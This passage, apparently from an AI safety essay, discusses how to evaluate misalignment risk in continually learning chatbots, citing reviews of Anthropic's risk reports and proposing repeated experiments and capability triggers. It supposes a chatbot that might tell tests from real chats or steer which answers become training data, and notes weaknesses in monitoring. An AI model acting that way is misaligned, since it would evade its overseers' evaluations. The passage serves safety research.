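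In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence suggested. Their review was light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

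Limited ability could also explain a good result in the pharmacy experiment. The chatbot might stay safe because it cannot write working malware, cannot tell a test from a real chat, or cannot work out which of its answers will become training data. Next year's model might not have these limits. The judge should count harmful attempts separately from harmful answers that would work. If attempts rise from 1% to 6% over the year while successes stay near zero, the chatbot has become less safe, and only its lack of skill prevents the harm.

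A good record in public use is also weaker evidence of safety for a continual learner. In a March review of Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. If the model had been a continual learner, those weeks would have been evidence about checkpoints that later updates had replaced.

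The company should therefore repeat the experiment whenever it changes the base model. It can count old runs towards the new 59 only if there is good reason to think that both models respond to training in the same way. It should also do new runs when it changes the reward, the training method or the chatbot's tools. To see whether the problem grows with ability, the experimenter could do ten runs each on a small, a medium and a large model from the same family.

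Learning can also make the chatbot more capable even if the base model stays the same. The weekly test should therefore include tasks that measure dangerous abilities, and the company should decide in advance what level will stop updates until new runs are complete. This trigger may fail. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Repeating the full experiment on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months, would protect the company if the ability tests miss a change.
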